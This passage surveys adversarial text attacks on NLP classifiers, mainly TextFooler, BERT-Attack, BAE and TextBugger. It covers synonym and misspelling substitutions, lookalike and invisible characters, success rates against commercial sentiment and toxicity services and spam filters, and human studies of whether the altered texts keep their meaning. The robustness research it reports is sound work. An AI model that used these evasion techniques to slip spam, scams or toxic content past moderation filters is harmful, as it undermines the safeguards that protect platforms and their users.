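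Other replacements break the grammar. In "A man with headphones is biking", TextFooler replaced "biking" with "motorcycle". Jin and colleagues explain that "biking" can be a noun as well as a verb, so a noun can pass the part-of-speech filter. In a worse example from Garg and Ramakrishnan, "This film offers many delights and surprises" became "This flick citations disparate revel and surprises".

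The third kind of error can change the correct label. Suppose an SNLI premise is "a kid with red hat is running" and the hypothesis is "a kid is running", which follows from it. If TextFooler replaces "kid" with "girl" in the hypothesis, it no longer follows, because the kid might be a boy. A classifier that now answers "neutral" is right, but the experiment counts its answer as a successful attack. The same replacement would rarely change the correct label of a film review, so whether a synonym is acceptable depends on the task.

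### Replacing the synonym list with a language model

In 2020, several groups tried to avoid such errors by getting candidates from BERT instead of a fixed list of neighbours. BERT is trained to predict hidden words from the words around them, so it can produce candidates that suit a particular sentence. But a word that fits is not necessarily a synonym. If an attacker hides "good" in "the food was good", BERT may well predict "bad".

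*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) dealt with this by giving BERT the unaltered text, with no words masked. The attack takes BERT's most likely predictions at each position, which tend to stay close to the original word. For sentiment tasks, it uses a dictionary to remove antonyms. One pass through BERT supplies candidates for the whole text. If BERT has split a rare word into pieces, the attack combines predictions for the pieces and keeps the most natural combinations.

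The table compares it with Jin and colleagues' results for TextFooler, with BERT as the victim model. The SNLI row is for changes to the hypothesis.

| Dataset | Accuracy after TextFooler | After BERT-Attack | Words changed, TextFooler | Words changed, BERT-Attack | Queries, TextFooler | Queries, BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 13.6% | 11.4% | 6.1% | 4.4% | 1,134 | 454 |
| AG News | 12.5% | 10.6% | 22.0% | 15.4% | 357 | 213 |
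| Fake news | 19.3% | 15.5% | 11.7% | 1.1% | 4,403 | 1,558 |
| SNLI | 4.0% | 7.4% | 18.5% | 12.4% | 60 | 16 |

BERT-Attack's main advantage over TextFooler is that it needs fewer changes and queries. It lowered accuracy by only a few more points than TextFooler on the first three datasets, and did worse on SNLI. The two attacks also apply different similarity rules, so part of the difference may come from those rules rather than from the language model.

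BAE, the attack by Garg and Ramakrishnan, does hide the word it replaces. It uses the sentence encoder to reject suggestions such as "bad", and requires each replacement to be the same part of speech. BAE can also insert a new word next to an important one. With replacements alone, it was weaker than TextFooler against BERT on six of the seven datasets. On MR, it left BERT with 44.1% accuracy, compared with 30.7% for TextFooler. When BAE could replace a word and also insert one beside it, accuracy fell to 19.2%.

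Garg and Ramakrishnan suspect that the replacements alone did poorly because the attacker and the victim were both versions of BERT. Words that one version rates as natural may not affect the other much. Against the WordLSTM, BAE's replacements did better than TextFooler's on six of the seven datasets, which is consistent with this explanation. BAE's sentences also read more naturally. In "Our server was great and we had perfect service", TextFooler replaced "great" with "tremendous" and "had perfect service" with "assumed faultless services", while BAE used "decent" and "had outstanding service".

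Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi gave BERT both the original text and a copy with the word hidden, so that BERT could use the word's meaning as well as its context. They then filtered the suggestions with the same counter-fitted vectors as TextFooler. Against a BERT victim on MR, their attack was only slightly stronger than TextFooler, lowering accuracy to 10.7% compared with TextFooler's 11.5%. But it increased grammatical errors by 0.7%, compared with 1.26% for TextFooler, and on SNLI by 1.9% compared with 9.7%. They admit that some of their candidates still aren't synonyms, and that running BERT again for every word slows the attack.

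*RL-ATTACK* (2026) criticizes TextFooler's synonym lists and BERT-Attack's predicted candidates because neither takes account of the particular victim model's weaknesses. The victim model only affects which candidates the attack keeps.

### TextFooler as a baseline in 2025 and 2026

TextFooler remains a common baseline partly because the TextAttack toolkit makes it easy to run. *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* (2025), which proposes a way to make language models more robust, used TextFooler with TextAttack's default settings. The paper notes that newer attacks exist but that TextAttack has limited support for them. *RTD-Guard* (2026) tested a detector of altered texts against TextFooler, PWWS, BAE and the stricter version of TextFooler from Morris and colleagues.

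TextFooler is also used to test models that classify texts linked in a network. The benchmark *ZeroGAR* (2026) mainly uses large language models to rewrite the texts, but their changes can be too easy to notice, so it adds TextFooler as its main test with subtler changes.

TextFooler is no longer a particularly strong attack. It had the lowest success rate of the five attacks tested in *WADBERT*, which attributes this to the nearest words in an embedding being less effective replacements. A model that resists TextFooler may therefore still fail against later attacks.

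Results reported for TextFooler are not always comparable. *EnsembleSHAP* (2026), which studies groups of models that vote on a label, left out the sentence check to raise the success rate. It also ranked the words on a single base model, because using the whole group would have taken too much computation. It assumed that the same words would matter to the group. In *LBA*, TextFooler and TextBugger received confidence scores, while the label-only attacks they were compared with did not.

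## TextBugger: misspellings, lookalike characters and near-synonyms

TextBugger can replace whole words, as TextFooler does, but it can also misspell them, for example by writing "foolish" as "fo0lish", with a zero. Li and colleagues call each altered word a "bug", and reason that people can usually still read a word after a few of its characters change.

### The five changes

TextBugger has five ways to alter a word. The examples below are from the paper.

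| Change | Rule | "foolish" | "awfully" | "cliches" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert | Put a space inside the word | f oolish | awfull y | clich es |
| Delete | Remove a random letter, but not the first or last | folish | awfuly | clichs |
| Swap | Exchange two neighbouring letters, but not the first or last | fooilsh | awfluly | clcihes |
| Substitute a character (Sub-C) | Use a lookalike, such as "0" for "o", or a neighbouring key, such as "n" for "m" | fo0lish | awfu1ly | c1iches |
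| Substitute the word (Sub-W) | Use one of the five nearest words in an embedding | silly | terribly | cliche |

Sub-W uses the GloVe embedding, which Stanford researchers built from counts of how often words occur together. Li and colleagues write that this guarantees neighbours with a similar meaning, but GloVe can place opposites close together. TextBugger doesn't use TextFooler's counter-fitted vectors or its part-of-speech filter. Li and colleagues don't explain how Sub-W picks one of the five neighbours.

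Some examples in the TextBugger paper break its stated rules. Li and colleagues say they insert a space only into words of fewer than six characters, because a longer word might split into two real words. But their table of examples shows a space inserted into each of its three words, all of which have seven letters. They also say they swap letters only in words of more than four letters, but one of their sample attacks swaps the last two letters of a four-letter swear word. The examples may only be illustrations, or the program may not have followed the rules. Anyone reimplementing the attack from the paper has to decide whether to follow the rules or the examples.

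Researchers still use these changes as a standard set. In *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026) tested SMS spam filters with six visible changes. Five match TextBugger's almost word for word, and the sixth inserts a random letter. They changed at most one character per keyword and did not alter web addresses or phone numbers, since a scam message is useless without them.

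Salman and colleagues also used two changes that are much harder to see. One replaces a letter with a lookalike from another alphabet, such as a Cyrillic "а" for a Latin "a", which even a careful reader can't spot, unlike the zero in "fo0lish". The other inserts invisible characters. Both changes remained intact after delivery to an Android phone and an iPhone in a small test with ten messages per condition.

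### Choosing the most damaging change

TextBugger tries the altered versions of a word one at a time and keeps the one that lowers the classifier's confidence most. For a text x with the correct label y, the score of a bug b is

score(b) = F_y(x) − F_y(x with b in place of the original word)

Suppose a word-based classifier rates "A foolish and predictable film" negative with a confidence of 0.96. The confidence scores in this example are invented. The length rule prevents TextBugger from inserting a space into "foolish", so it has four versions of the word to test.

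| Version | Confidence in "negative" | Score |
|---|---|---|
| folish | 0.90 | 0.06 |
| fooilsh | 0.62 | 0.34 |
| fo0lish | 0.62 | 0.34 |
| silly | 0.93 | 0.03 |

In this example, "folish" is a common enough typo to have its own entry in the classifier's dictionary, with a vector close to that of "foolish". The dictionary contains neither "fooilsh" nor "fo0lish", so the classifier gives both the same "unknown" vector and they tie. The paper doesn't specify how TextBugger breaks ties.

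TextBugger checks the similarity limit of 0.8 only after it has chosen a bug. If the most damaging bug takes the text to the limit or below, the attack ends, even if the label has just changed or a slightly weaker bug would have passed. TextFooler avoids this by rejecting unsuitable candidates before it chooses. TextBugger also applies its best bug without checking that it lowers the confidence. If every bug raised the confidence, TextBugger would use the one that raised it least.

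The limit probably matters less for long texts, where changing one word has little effect on the vector for the whole text. In the white-box tests on IMDB, almost 90% of the adversarial texts had a similarity of at least 0.9, well above the limit.

### Why a misspelling hides a word

A word-based classifier treats a misspelling as "unknown" only if it is missing from the dictionary. It usually is, because there are about 8 billion (26^7) possible strings of seven letters, and a dictionary contains only a tiny fraction of them.

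A misspelling of this kind mostly removes evidence, whereas a synonym can also add some. One of the paper's examples is a review that begins "I love these awful 80's summer camp movies", which a convolutional network rated negative with 99.8% confidence. After TextBugger made six changes, the network rated it positive with 81.0% confidence. The attack misspelled "awful", "cliches", "embarrassingly" and "foolish" but left "love" and "best" intact. The words the network could still recognize may simply have resembled praise.

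Another change in that review replaced "no" with "No", which the program counts as a Sub-W replacement. Li and colleagues found that capitalisation often affected predictions, both in their own models and in online services. They suggest that the embeddings have separate vectors for the capitalised and lower-case forms. Changing capitalisation would not work on the version of BERT that Jin and colleagues attacked, because it converts all text to lower case.

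### When a model reads word pieces or characters

Neither Li and colleagues nor Jin and colleagues tested TextBugger on BERT, so their papers don't show how well its misspellings work against a model that takes word pieces as input. Such a model might split "fo0lish" into "fo", "0" and "lish", which seldom occur together, and would have to infer the meaning from these pieces and the surrounding words.

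Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026), in *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, measured how many tokens a misspelling changes. With 10% of the characters or words in a text altered, replacing one character changed 2.7 to 3.7 tokens, while deleting a word changed 1.0 to 1.7. The paper's headline ratio, between 4 and 10, is larger because it compares equal shares of altered characters and words, and a text has many more characters than words. Token counts exaggerate the damage from misspellings, however, because when both kinds of change disturbed the same number of tokens, word changes shifted the model's representation of the text about three times as far as character changes.

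A model that reads single characters doesn't have this problem, because one wrong letter changes only one token. Tao and colleagues trained such a model and three word-piece models in the same way to judge how similar two sentences are. They then gave each character a 10% chance of being replaced, which alters about half of all seven-letter words. The character model kept 70% of its original performance, and the word-piece models kept 49% to 55%. When they deleted words instead, all four models kept 85% to 90%.

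In *TokSuite*, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025) trained 14 language models that differed only in their tokenization. On English questions with spelling and grammar mistakes, accuracy fell by 11% on average relative to the clean questions. It fell by only 4% for a model that reads text as bytes, the units in which computers store characters. But on a broader set of errors that included typing mistakes, stray spaces and lookalike characters, this model's accuracy fell by 14%, close to the average of 15%. The English test has only 40 basic questions, each in several altered versions, so small differences between models may not mean much.

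Larger models seem to cope better with broken words. In *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025) fed correctly spelled school mathematics problems to language models one character at a time. The accuracy of Qwen3-32B, which has 32 billion parameters, fell from 95.6% to 93.0%, while that of a version with 0.6 billion parameters fell from 58.9% to 24.0%. Altıntaş and colleagues found that model size made little difference to how well models handled most kinds of altered text, except noise such as typing errors.

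Training also affects robustness. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) tested models on instructions split into single characters. It reports that models with only general training on text could not produce sensible output, while versions trained further to follow instructions were much more robust.

Actual misspellings also do limited harm to large models. *LiteToken* (2026), which proposes removing rarely used pieces from a model's vocabulary, gives the example of "asssembly". A tokenizer that has "assembly" as a single token splits the misspelling into two pieces, one of which, "sembly", is rare. When questions contained such errors, accuracy fell by 1.78% for a model with 8 billion parameters and 0.98% for one with 32 billion.

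These experiments show only roughly how well such models would withstand TextBugger. Most alter text at random or in a fixed way, while TextBugger picks the words that matter most and keeps the most damaging of several misspellings for each. A model that tolerates typical errors can still fail on the few that an attacker selects. Reading text character by character doesn't guarantee safety either, since DeepWordBug roughly halved the accuracy of a character-based network in 2018.

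### White-box results

Li and colleagues first attacked three models they had trained themselves: logistic regression (a simple model that adds up weighted evidence for each label), a convolutional network and an LSTM. Each cell gives the attack success rate, followed by the share of words changed.

| Model | MR | IMDB | Toxic comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 92.7% (6.1%) | 95.2% (4.9%) | 92.3% (10.3%) |
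| Convolutional network | 85.1% (9.8%) | 90.5% (4.2%) | 82.5% (10.8%) |
| LSTM | 80.2% (10.2%) | 86.7% (6.9%) | 94.8% (9.5%) |

Li and colleagues conclude that the linear model is easier to fool than the neural networks. This held for both sets of film reviews, but the LSTM was the easiest to fool on toxic comments.

Some of these figures differ elsewhere in the paper. A second table gives 88.2% instead of 80.2% for the LSTM on MR, and 82.1% instead of 85.1% for the convolutional network. The first difference alone reverses the order of the two networks on MR. Li and colleagues report averages over five runs, but don't say whether the two tables come from different runs.

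### Commercial services in 2018

In the black-box tests, Li and colleagues attacked ten sentiment classifiers and five detectors of toxic comments. Most were online services whose models they could not inspect. The exceptions included Facebook's fastText, which they ran on their own computer. They compared TextBugger with DeepWordBug on the same services. The table shows some of the results. The last column covers only TextBugger.

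| Service | Texts | Original accuracy | DeepWordBug success | TextBugger success | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | IMDB | 75.3% | 68.1% | 100.0% | 1.2% |
| Microsoft Azure | IMDB | 89.6% | 56.3% | 100.0% | 5.7% |
| IBM Watson | IMDB | 89.6% | 34.5% | 97.1% | 8.6% |
| Facebook fastText | IMDB | 86.7% | 67.0% | 85.4% | 5.0% |
| Google Cloud NLP | IMDB | 85.3% | 43.6% | 70.1% | 1.9% |
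| Google Perspective | Toxic comments | 98.7% | 33.5% | 60.1% | 5.6% |
| ParallelDots | Toxic comments | 72.4% | 79.3% | 82.1% | 4.0% |

TextBugger needed the fewest changes to fool Amazon's service, on average fewer than three words per review. In one example, the service rated a review negative with 100% confidence. TextBugger put a space in "weak", changed the "o" in "Unfortunately" to a zero and changed the "l" in "terrible" to a "1". The service then rated the review positive with 89% confidence.

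TextBugger fooled Google's sentiment service less often on IMDB, but it succeeded on 86.9% of the shorter MR texts. The toxicity detectors were generally harder to fool than the sentiment classifiers, with attack success rates between 58.2% and 82.1%. Against Aylien's detector, TextBugger changed 32.0% of the words, or about 18 in an average comment. It changed at most 7.0% against the other four, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

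TextBugger beat DeepWordBug in all 25 comparisons. Its average success rate over the ten sentiment classifiers was 89% on IMDB and 90% on MR, compared with 51% and 63% for DeepWordBug. Li and colleagues attribute the lead to TextBugger testing several misspellings, whereas DeepWordBug picks one at random. But TextBugger can also replace a word with a near-synonym, and it selects sentences before words, so the experiment doesn't show how much each difference contributed.

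The paper lists DeepWordBug as changing 10% of the words in every test, so Li and colleagues seem to have fixed this share in advance. The figure therefore doesn't measure how few changes DeepWordBug needed, but TextBugger usually succeeded more often while changing less of the text. TextBugger was also faster, probably because it scores only the words in the sentences it attacks. On Amazon's service, it took 4.6 seconds per IMDB review, compared with 44 seconds for DeepWordBug.

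The companies have since replaced or retrained the services that Li and colleagues attacked, so none of these percentages describes a current product. The researchers reported their findings to the companies, which said they would fix the problems in the next version.

In *A New Generation of Perspective API* (2022), Lees, Sorensen and colleagues describe a new model for Perspective that reads bytes and learns how to group them. They tested it on English comments in which they had replaced up to half of the letters with lookalikes, such as "4" or "@" for "a". The new model beat the existing Perspective service and two word-piece models at every level of replacement, although all four got worse as more letters changed. The replacements were random, so the test doesn't show how well the new model would withstand TextBugger.

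Jigsaw, the Google unit behind Perspective, introduced the new model in December 2021 for ten additional languages. The launch did not change the English service, but Lees and colleagues planned to move the other languages to the new model over time. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Perspective will shut down after 31 December 2026.

### Which changes the attack chose

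On IMDB, TextBugger mostly inserted spaces when it attacked Microsoft's and Amazon's services. Against IBM Watson and fastText, it mostly substituted characters. It also substituted characters most often against all five toxicity detectors, and replaced whole words least often.

Li and colleagues suggest that substituted characters work well because people rarely make such errors by accident. Swapped or missing letters are common typing mistakes, so an embedding built from web pages may include words misspelled that way, but it is less likely to include "fo0lish". This explanation fits a word-based model, though they could not check how the commercial services split their text. Ties may also have affected the counts, since every misspelling outside a classifier's dictionary has the same effect.

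In practice, then, TextBugger was mainly a misspelling attack. Its results in 2018 say little about how well its near-synonyms would work alone.

### TextBugger and TextFooler side by side

| | TextBugger | TextFooler |
|---|---|---|
| Unit changed | Characters within a word, or the whole word | The whole word |
| Candidates | Four kinds of misspelling and a near neighbour from GloVe | Up to 50 near neighbours from counter-fitted vectors |
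| Constraints | Similarity of the whole text above 0.8, and length rules for spaces and swaps | Word similarity, part of speech and sentence similarity, with stop words excluded |
| Access | Gradients or confidence scores | Confidence scores |
| Typical failure | Visible errors that a spelling checker can correct | Words with the wrong sense or grammar |

TextBugger has fewer candidates than TextFooler, so it needs fewer queries per word but has less choice when the first options fail. TextFooler can sometimes find a replacement that leaves no obvious trace, if the word has a good synonym. Sabir, Babar and Gaire (2021), in *ReinforceBug*, criticise both approaches, arguing that misspellings make a text look unnatural and that several synonyms in one sentence spoil its fluency.

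Sabir and colleagues also point out that synonym attacks are poorly suited to informal writing such as tweets, which already contains slang and misspellings. TextFooler can replace a word only if the word is in its embedding. TextBugger can still change the letters of an unfamiliar word, and an extra typo stands out less in a tweet than in a newspaper article.

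## When an altered text still counts as an adversarial example

An attack's success rate includes texts whose correct label has changed and texts too garbled for anyone to post. The number of successes left after removing these texts depends on the test used to exclude them.

### Four constraints

Morris and colleagues sort the constraints an attacker may adopt into four kinds and illustrate each with Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?"

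| Constraint | Requirement | A version that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning | The text still means the same | "...to a winter's day?" |
| Grammar | The change adds no grammatical errors | "Shall I compares thee..." |
| Overlap | Most of the characters or words stay the same | "Shall i conpp$haaare thee to a 5umm3r's day?" |
| Non-suspicion | A reader wouldn't suspect a change | "Am I gonna compare thee..." |

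TextFooler broke three of these constraints in its attacks on BERT. It changed the meaning of "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" by writing "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". It broke the grammar of "A grating, emaciated flick" by writing "A grates, lanky flick". It also replaced "Great character interaction" with "Gargantuan character interaction", which is grammatical but is a phrase few reviewers would write.

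None of the four constraints directly requires the correct label to stay the same. The meaning constraint usually ensures that it does, but Morris and colleagues give an exception. If a classifier sorts passages into modern and early modern English, replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning and changes the correct label. It is probably more common for an edit to change the meaning but not the correct label, as when a positive restaurant review is altered to praise the chicken instead of the turkey.

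In *Elephant in the Room*, Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2020) make keeping the label a separate criterion and argue that only people can judge whether an altered text meets it. Without this criterion, an attack on a sentiment classifier could trivially succeed by replacing "amazing" with "awful".

### What the attacks' developers found

To evaluate TextFooler, two native English speakers judged 100 altered sentences from MR and 100 from SNLI. They gave the altered text the same label as the original in 92% of cases on MR and 85% on SNLI. They rated grammar from 1 to 5, and the altered sentences scored 4.01 on MR and 4.27 on SNLI, compared with 4.22 and 4.50 for the originals. They also rated each pair of texts as similar (1 point), ambiguous (0.5) or dissimilar (0). The average was 0.91 on MR and 0.86 on SNLI.

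The SNLI result casts some doubt on the attack's success rate on that dataset, since the correct label may have changed in the other 15% of cases. Part of that 15% is probably ordinary inconsistency, because people don't always label the same pair of sentences the same way. The paper doesn't measure how often that happens with unaltered texts.

TextBugger's developers ran a larger study on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. 297 workers gave 3,177 labels to original and altered film reviews and online comments. They correctly labelled 95.5% of the original texts and 94.9% of the altered ones. Most of the mistakes came from a few ambiguous texts.

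The workers also marked words that looked wrong. They found 30.1% of TextBugger's changes and 38.0% of the errors that were already in the texts. Inserted spaces were the easiest changes to find, and replaced words were the hardest. They often noticed a zero in place of an "o", but seldom a "1" in place of an "l".

These results are good evidence that TextBugger's changes leave the correct label intact, but weaker evidence that readers don't notice them, because a text usually contains several. If a reader has a 30% chance of noticing each of five changes, the chance of noticing at least one is about 83%. A reader who notices one may still take it for an ordinary typo, and the study didn't measure whether readers thought a text as a whole looked altered.

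### Asking whether the meaning survived

Morris and colleagues ran their own human evaluation of TextFooler and the genetic attack. For each attack and dataset, ten Mechanical Turk workers judged each of 100 successful examples. The workers saw the original and altered texts side by side, with the differences highlighted, and rated their agreement with the statement "The changes between these two passages preserve the original meaning" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

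Morris and colleagues set the pass mark at 4 ("agree"). TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack 2.70. The workers often disagreed. On average, only about five of the ten chose the most common answer.

Morris and colleagues checked grammar with LanguageTool, which found more errors in the altered text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's examples and 32% of the genetic attack's. Many were errors people rarely make. Across 3,115 examples from both attacks, the number of times "a" or "an" came before a plural rose from 20 to 294.

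In a test for suspicion, workers saw a shuffled mix of original MR sentences and ones altered by TextFooler, and judged whether each was real or computer-altered. They were right on 69.2% of all the sentences, where guessing would give 50%. They flagged 57% of the altered sentences and, wrongly, 18.6% of the originals, so 43% of the altered sentences passed as real.

Morris and colleagues also print ten randomly chosen attempts on MR, and some of TextFooler's successes there look invalid. TextFooler changed "hardly memorable" to "just memorable", "powerful enough" to "pompous enough", and "beautifully articulated portrayals" to "terribly jointed portrayals". In each case, the new words make the classifier's new label more plausible, and a reader might well agree with it.

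### Why the question changes the verdict

The two studies of TextFooler seem to contradict each other. In one, workers gave its altered MR texts 3.37 out of 5 for keeping the original meaning, or about 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the earlier study, by TextFooler's developers, judges gave its texts 0.91 for similarity.

Morris and colleagues blame the word "similar". "The film was riveting" and "The film was baffling" share three of their four words, so someone could reasonably call them similar but would be unlikely to agree that the change preserves the meaning. Morris and colleagues warn that Mechanical Turk's ready-made form, which asks how similar two sentences are, favours synonym attacks for this reason.

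However, the wording may not explain the whole gap, because the studies also used different victim models, scales and numbers of judges. Neither paper reports answers to both questions about the same texts.

A later survey found a similar effect for grammar. For *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023), Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy questioned 378 people about nine attacks that replace words. When participants saw only the altered text, they reported grammatical errors in 23.7% of BERT-Attack's texts, the lowest share of the nine. When they also saw the original and had to say whether the attack had added errors, the share was 55.4%, the highest. CLARE, which also takes its words from a language model, went from the highest share (53.8%) to the lowest (16.4%). The two parts of the survey used different texts, so the percentages are not directly comparable, but that alone is unlikely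 to have reversed the two attacks' rankings.

Whether people are asked about the label or the meaning matters even more. Replacing "ride" with "motorbike" makes a film review nonsensical but doesn't necessarily change whether it is positive. TextFooler's scores of 92% for labels and 3.28 for meaning can therefore both be accurate.

### TextFooler under stricter rules

Morris and colleagues used human judgments to set the limits in TFAdjusted, their stricter version of TextFooler. Workers first rated whether replacing one word with another generally preserves a sentence's meaning, and the researchers used these ratings to set a minimum word similarity of 0.9. With that limit in place, other workers rated texts made with five different limits on sentence similarity. When the limit was 0.98, these workers agreed on average that the altered texts kept their meaning.

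TFAdjusted measures sentence similarity with a version of BERT instead of the Universal Sentence Encoder, so its threshold of 0.98 is not on the same scale as TextFooler's. TFAdjusted also rejects any change that adds an error LanguageTool detects.

The table shows attack success rates against BERT, including the rates when TFAdjusted's constraints are removed one at a time. The last two rows give the average ratings for meaning.

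| | IMDB | Yelp | MR | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 85.0% | 93.2% | 86.6% | 94.5% |
| TFAdjusted | 13.9% | 5.3% | 10.6% | 7.2% |
| TFAdjusted without the grammar check | 15.0% | 5.8% | 11.6% | 9.0% |
| TFAdjusted without the sentence limit | 45.0% | 22.9% | 28.7% | 31.2% |
| TFAdjusted without the word limit | 87.1% | 74.6% | 52.9% | 69.8% |
| Meaning rating, TextFooler | 3.41 | 3.05 | 3.37 | – |
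| Meaning rating, TFAdjusted | 4.06 | 3.94 | 4.18 | – |

The word limit lowers the success rate far more than the other two constraints. On IMDB, removing it brings the success rate back to TextFooler's level, even with the other two in place. The grammar check barely changes the success rate. Looser constraints also explain TextFooler's published lead over the genetic attack.

TFAdjusted's examples were also harder to spot. Workers could tell real from altered MR sentences with 58.8% accuracy, about ten points lower than for TextFooler. In one example, the attack changed "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" to "Skip the films...", and BERT's prediction went from negative to positive, although the sentence was still clearly negative.

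Morris and colleagues conclude that models are fairly robust to synonym attacks that preserve meaning and grammar. This may overstate the models' robustness, because Berger and colleagues found that a word-similarity limit of 0.9 leaves the average word with fewer than one possible replacement, so TFAdjusted often has nothing to try. Its low success rate shows that TextFooler has few good synonyms to choose from. An attack with a better source of paraphrases could satisfy the same constraints and succeed more often.

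### Why the automatic checks miss bad synonyms

In *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, Chiang and Lee (2022) looked for the cause of the poor replacements. They took AG News texts that TextFooler had attacked and listed the 30 nearest neighbours of each replaced word in the counter-fitted vectors. They then looked these up in WordNet, a database that groups English words by sense.

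| Type of neighbour | Average number out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Synonym in the right sense | 0.22 |
| Synonym in a different sense | 1.01 |
| Another form of the same word | 1.55 |
| Antonym | 0 |
| Anything else | 27.22 |

Chiang and Lee explain the difference between the first two rows with the sentence "I highly recommend it", where "commend" fits the intended sense of "recommend" but "urge" fits a different one. They regard most of the words in the last row as unrelated to the original. However, they didn't ask people to check, and WordNet is a strict standard, so some of these words may be acceptable in a film review. TextFooler also filters its candidates before using them, so the list overstates the share of bad words in its output.

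The filters also have weaknesses. Chiang and Lee scored how well word similarity separates right-sense synonyms from other replacements, on a scale where 1.0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. It scored 0.980 for antonyms, which counter-fitting is designed to push away, but only 0.627 for synonyms in the wrong sense and 0.433 for other forms of the same word. The last score is below chance because another form of a word, such as "recommends" for "recommend", is typically closer to it than a true synonym is. Raising the minimum word similarity therefore tends to keep changes of word form and reject real synonyms.

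The sentence check barely depends on what the new words mean. When Chiang and Lee replaced words with their antonyms, similarity fell about as much as it did with synonyms. It mostly stayed above 0.80 even after they put in up to ten random common words. Attacks often set the minimum similarity at about 0.85 or lower.

TFAdjusted relies on LanguageTool to reject wrong word forms, but LanguageTool misses most of them. Chiang and Lee took 1,039 sentences in which LanguageTool had found no errors and changed an average of 4.37 verbs per sentence to the wrong form. LanguageTool then reported an average of 0.97 errors per sentence. Chiang and Lee also say that TFAdjusted's replacements are often ungrammatical verb forms that LanguageTool missed. Morris and colleagues report that TFAdjusted's examples add no grammatical errors, but they counted only the errors that LanguageTool found.

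### Later studies with readers

Dyrmishi and colleagues compared more attacks in a single survey than anyone before them. They used sentiment texts of up to 50 words and a smaller version of BERT as the victim model. The table shows five of the nine attacks. "FGA" is a faster version of the genetic attack. The last column uses a scale from 1 to 4.

| Texts | Readers gave the correct label | Readers thought it computer-altered | Meaning preserved |
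|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 88.8% | 21.4% | – |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% | 2.47 |
| FGA | 84.2% | 46.5% | 2.67 |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% | 2.09 |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 63.9% | 2.07 |
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% | 1.70 |

Readers' accuracy in labeling TextFooler's texts differed from their accuracy on the originals by about three points, which is not statistically significant. They labeled BAE's texts correctly only slightly more often than chance, although they found them suspicious less often than TextFooler's. BAE takes its words from BERT, which can suggest a word that reads naturally but has the opposite meaning. So fluent output doesn't show that an attack has kept the label, and many of BAE's successes may not be adversarial examples.

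The survey probably overstates how suspicious readers would be in practice. Participants knew that some texts had been altered by a computer, and half of the texts in the first part had been. Dyrmishi and colleagues also chose examples evenly across amounts of change, so heavily altered texts may be more common in the survey than in an attack's usual output. Readers found texts with more altered words more suspicious, but were no less likely to label them correctly.

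Readers became suspicious mostly because a text was unclear. They judged 86.8% of the least clear altered texts to be computer-altered, but only 25.5% of the clearest. Dyrmishi and colleagues left out attacks that change characters, such as most of TextBugger's, because readers notice these changes easily and spelling checkers can reverse them.

TextFooler may preserve labels less well on tasks other than sentiment classification. In *AdvExpander*, Shao, Liu and colleagues (2020) had three workers label each of 200 altered texts from each of two datasets. On IMDB, people labelled 84.0% of TextFooler's texts correctly, compared with 88.0% of the originals. On Quora question pairs, where the task is to decide whether two questions have the same meaning, accuracy fell from 85.0% to 71.5%. In one example, TextFooler replaced "mechanical" in "mechanical engineer" with "mechanised".

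The same sensitivity to small changes in meaning would explain why TextFooler's developers found less agreement on SNLI, another comparison task, than on MR. Shao and colleagues were promoting a rival attack, but their IMDB result is close to what Dyrmishi and colleagues found for sentiment.

Chiang and Lee cite another human evaluation, in which Hauser and colleagues (2021) found that TextFooler, BERT-Attack and BAE do not preserve the meaning of the original text.

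### TextFooler compared with other attacks

Despite its low rating for meaning, TextFooler was generally the best of the six attacks that Xu and colleagues compared across their measures of quality. They adjusted each attack so that it lowered the classifier's accuracy by a similar amount. Otherwise, an attack could more easily produce tidy text by doing little damage.

Of the five attacks compared with TextFooler, the three that shift word vectors along a gradient mostly produced incoherent text. Xu and colleagues showed people texts from only the three strongest attacks. HotFlip, a white-box attack that uses gradients to choose which word to replace, came closest to TextFooler. On Yelp reviews of up to 50 words, TextFooler was the only one of the three whose texts people generally accepted as paraphrases. When the attacks had cut accuracy to about 70%, people rated TextFooler's texts slightly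 more natural than the originals, but this difference may be due to chance because there were only 50 texts per attack at each level of accuracy.

Xu and colleagues still criticize all the attacks. They found that every method became worse at keeping the original sentiment when used to fool the classifier, and they describe this as a way of cheating. Their ranking is therefore compatible with the low scores that Morris and colleagues reported.

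### What the attacker needs the text to do

Which constraints matter depends on the attacker's purpose. Morris and colleagues give the example of someone who uploads an illegal copy of a document, altered to get past a filter. The people who download it know it has been altered and don't mind, as long as they can still read it, so the text must keep its meaning but doesn't have to meet the non-suspicion constraint. A student trying to fool a plagiarism checker also needs correct grammar, because a teacher will read the essay.

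Dyrmishi and colleagues emphasize that some adversarial text must still have its intended effect on a human reader. Awkward wording can reveal that an email is phishing, and hate speech that no longer reads as hateful has failed even if it gets past the classifier. They conclude that attacks would succeed less often in systems that involve people than tests on models alone suggest.

The links in altered spam must still work, but none of the four constraints covers this. Sabir and colleagues counted how many web addresses TextBugger and TextFooler altered in four datasets.

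| Dataset | TextBugger | TextFooler |
|---|---|---|
| Tweets (spam or not) | 97.7% | 99.1% |
| Enron emails (spam or not) | 35.2% | 9.1% |
| Toxic comments | 45.1% | 28.6% |
| Yelp reviews | 6.3% | 4.7% |

Sabir and colleagues seem to have used a lower minimum similarity for TextBugger than its developers did, so their figures may not describe the published attack. The altered texts in their tests had an average similarity of 0.59 to 0.67 to the originals, well below the published minimum of 0.8.

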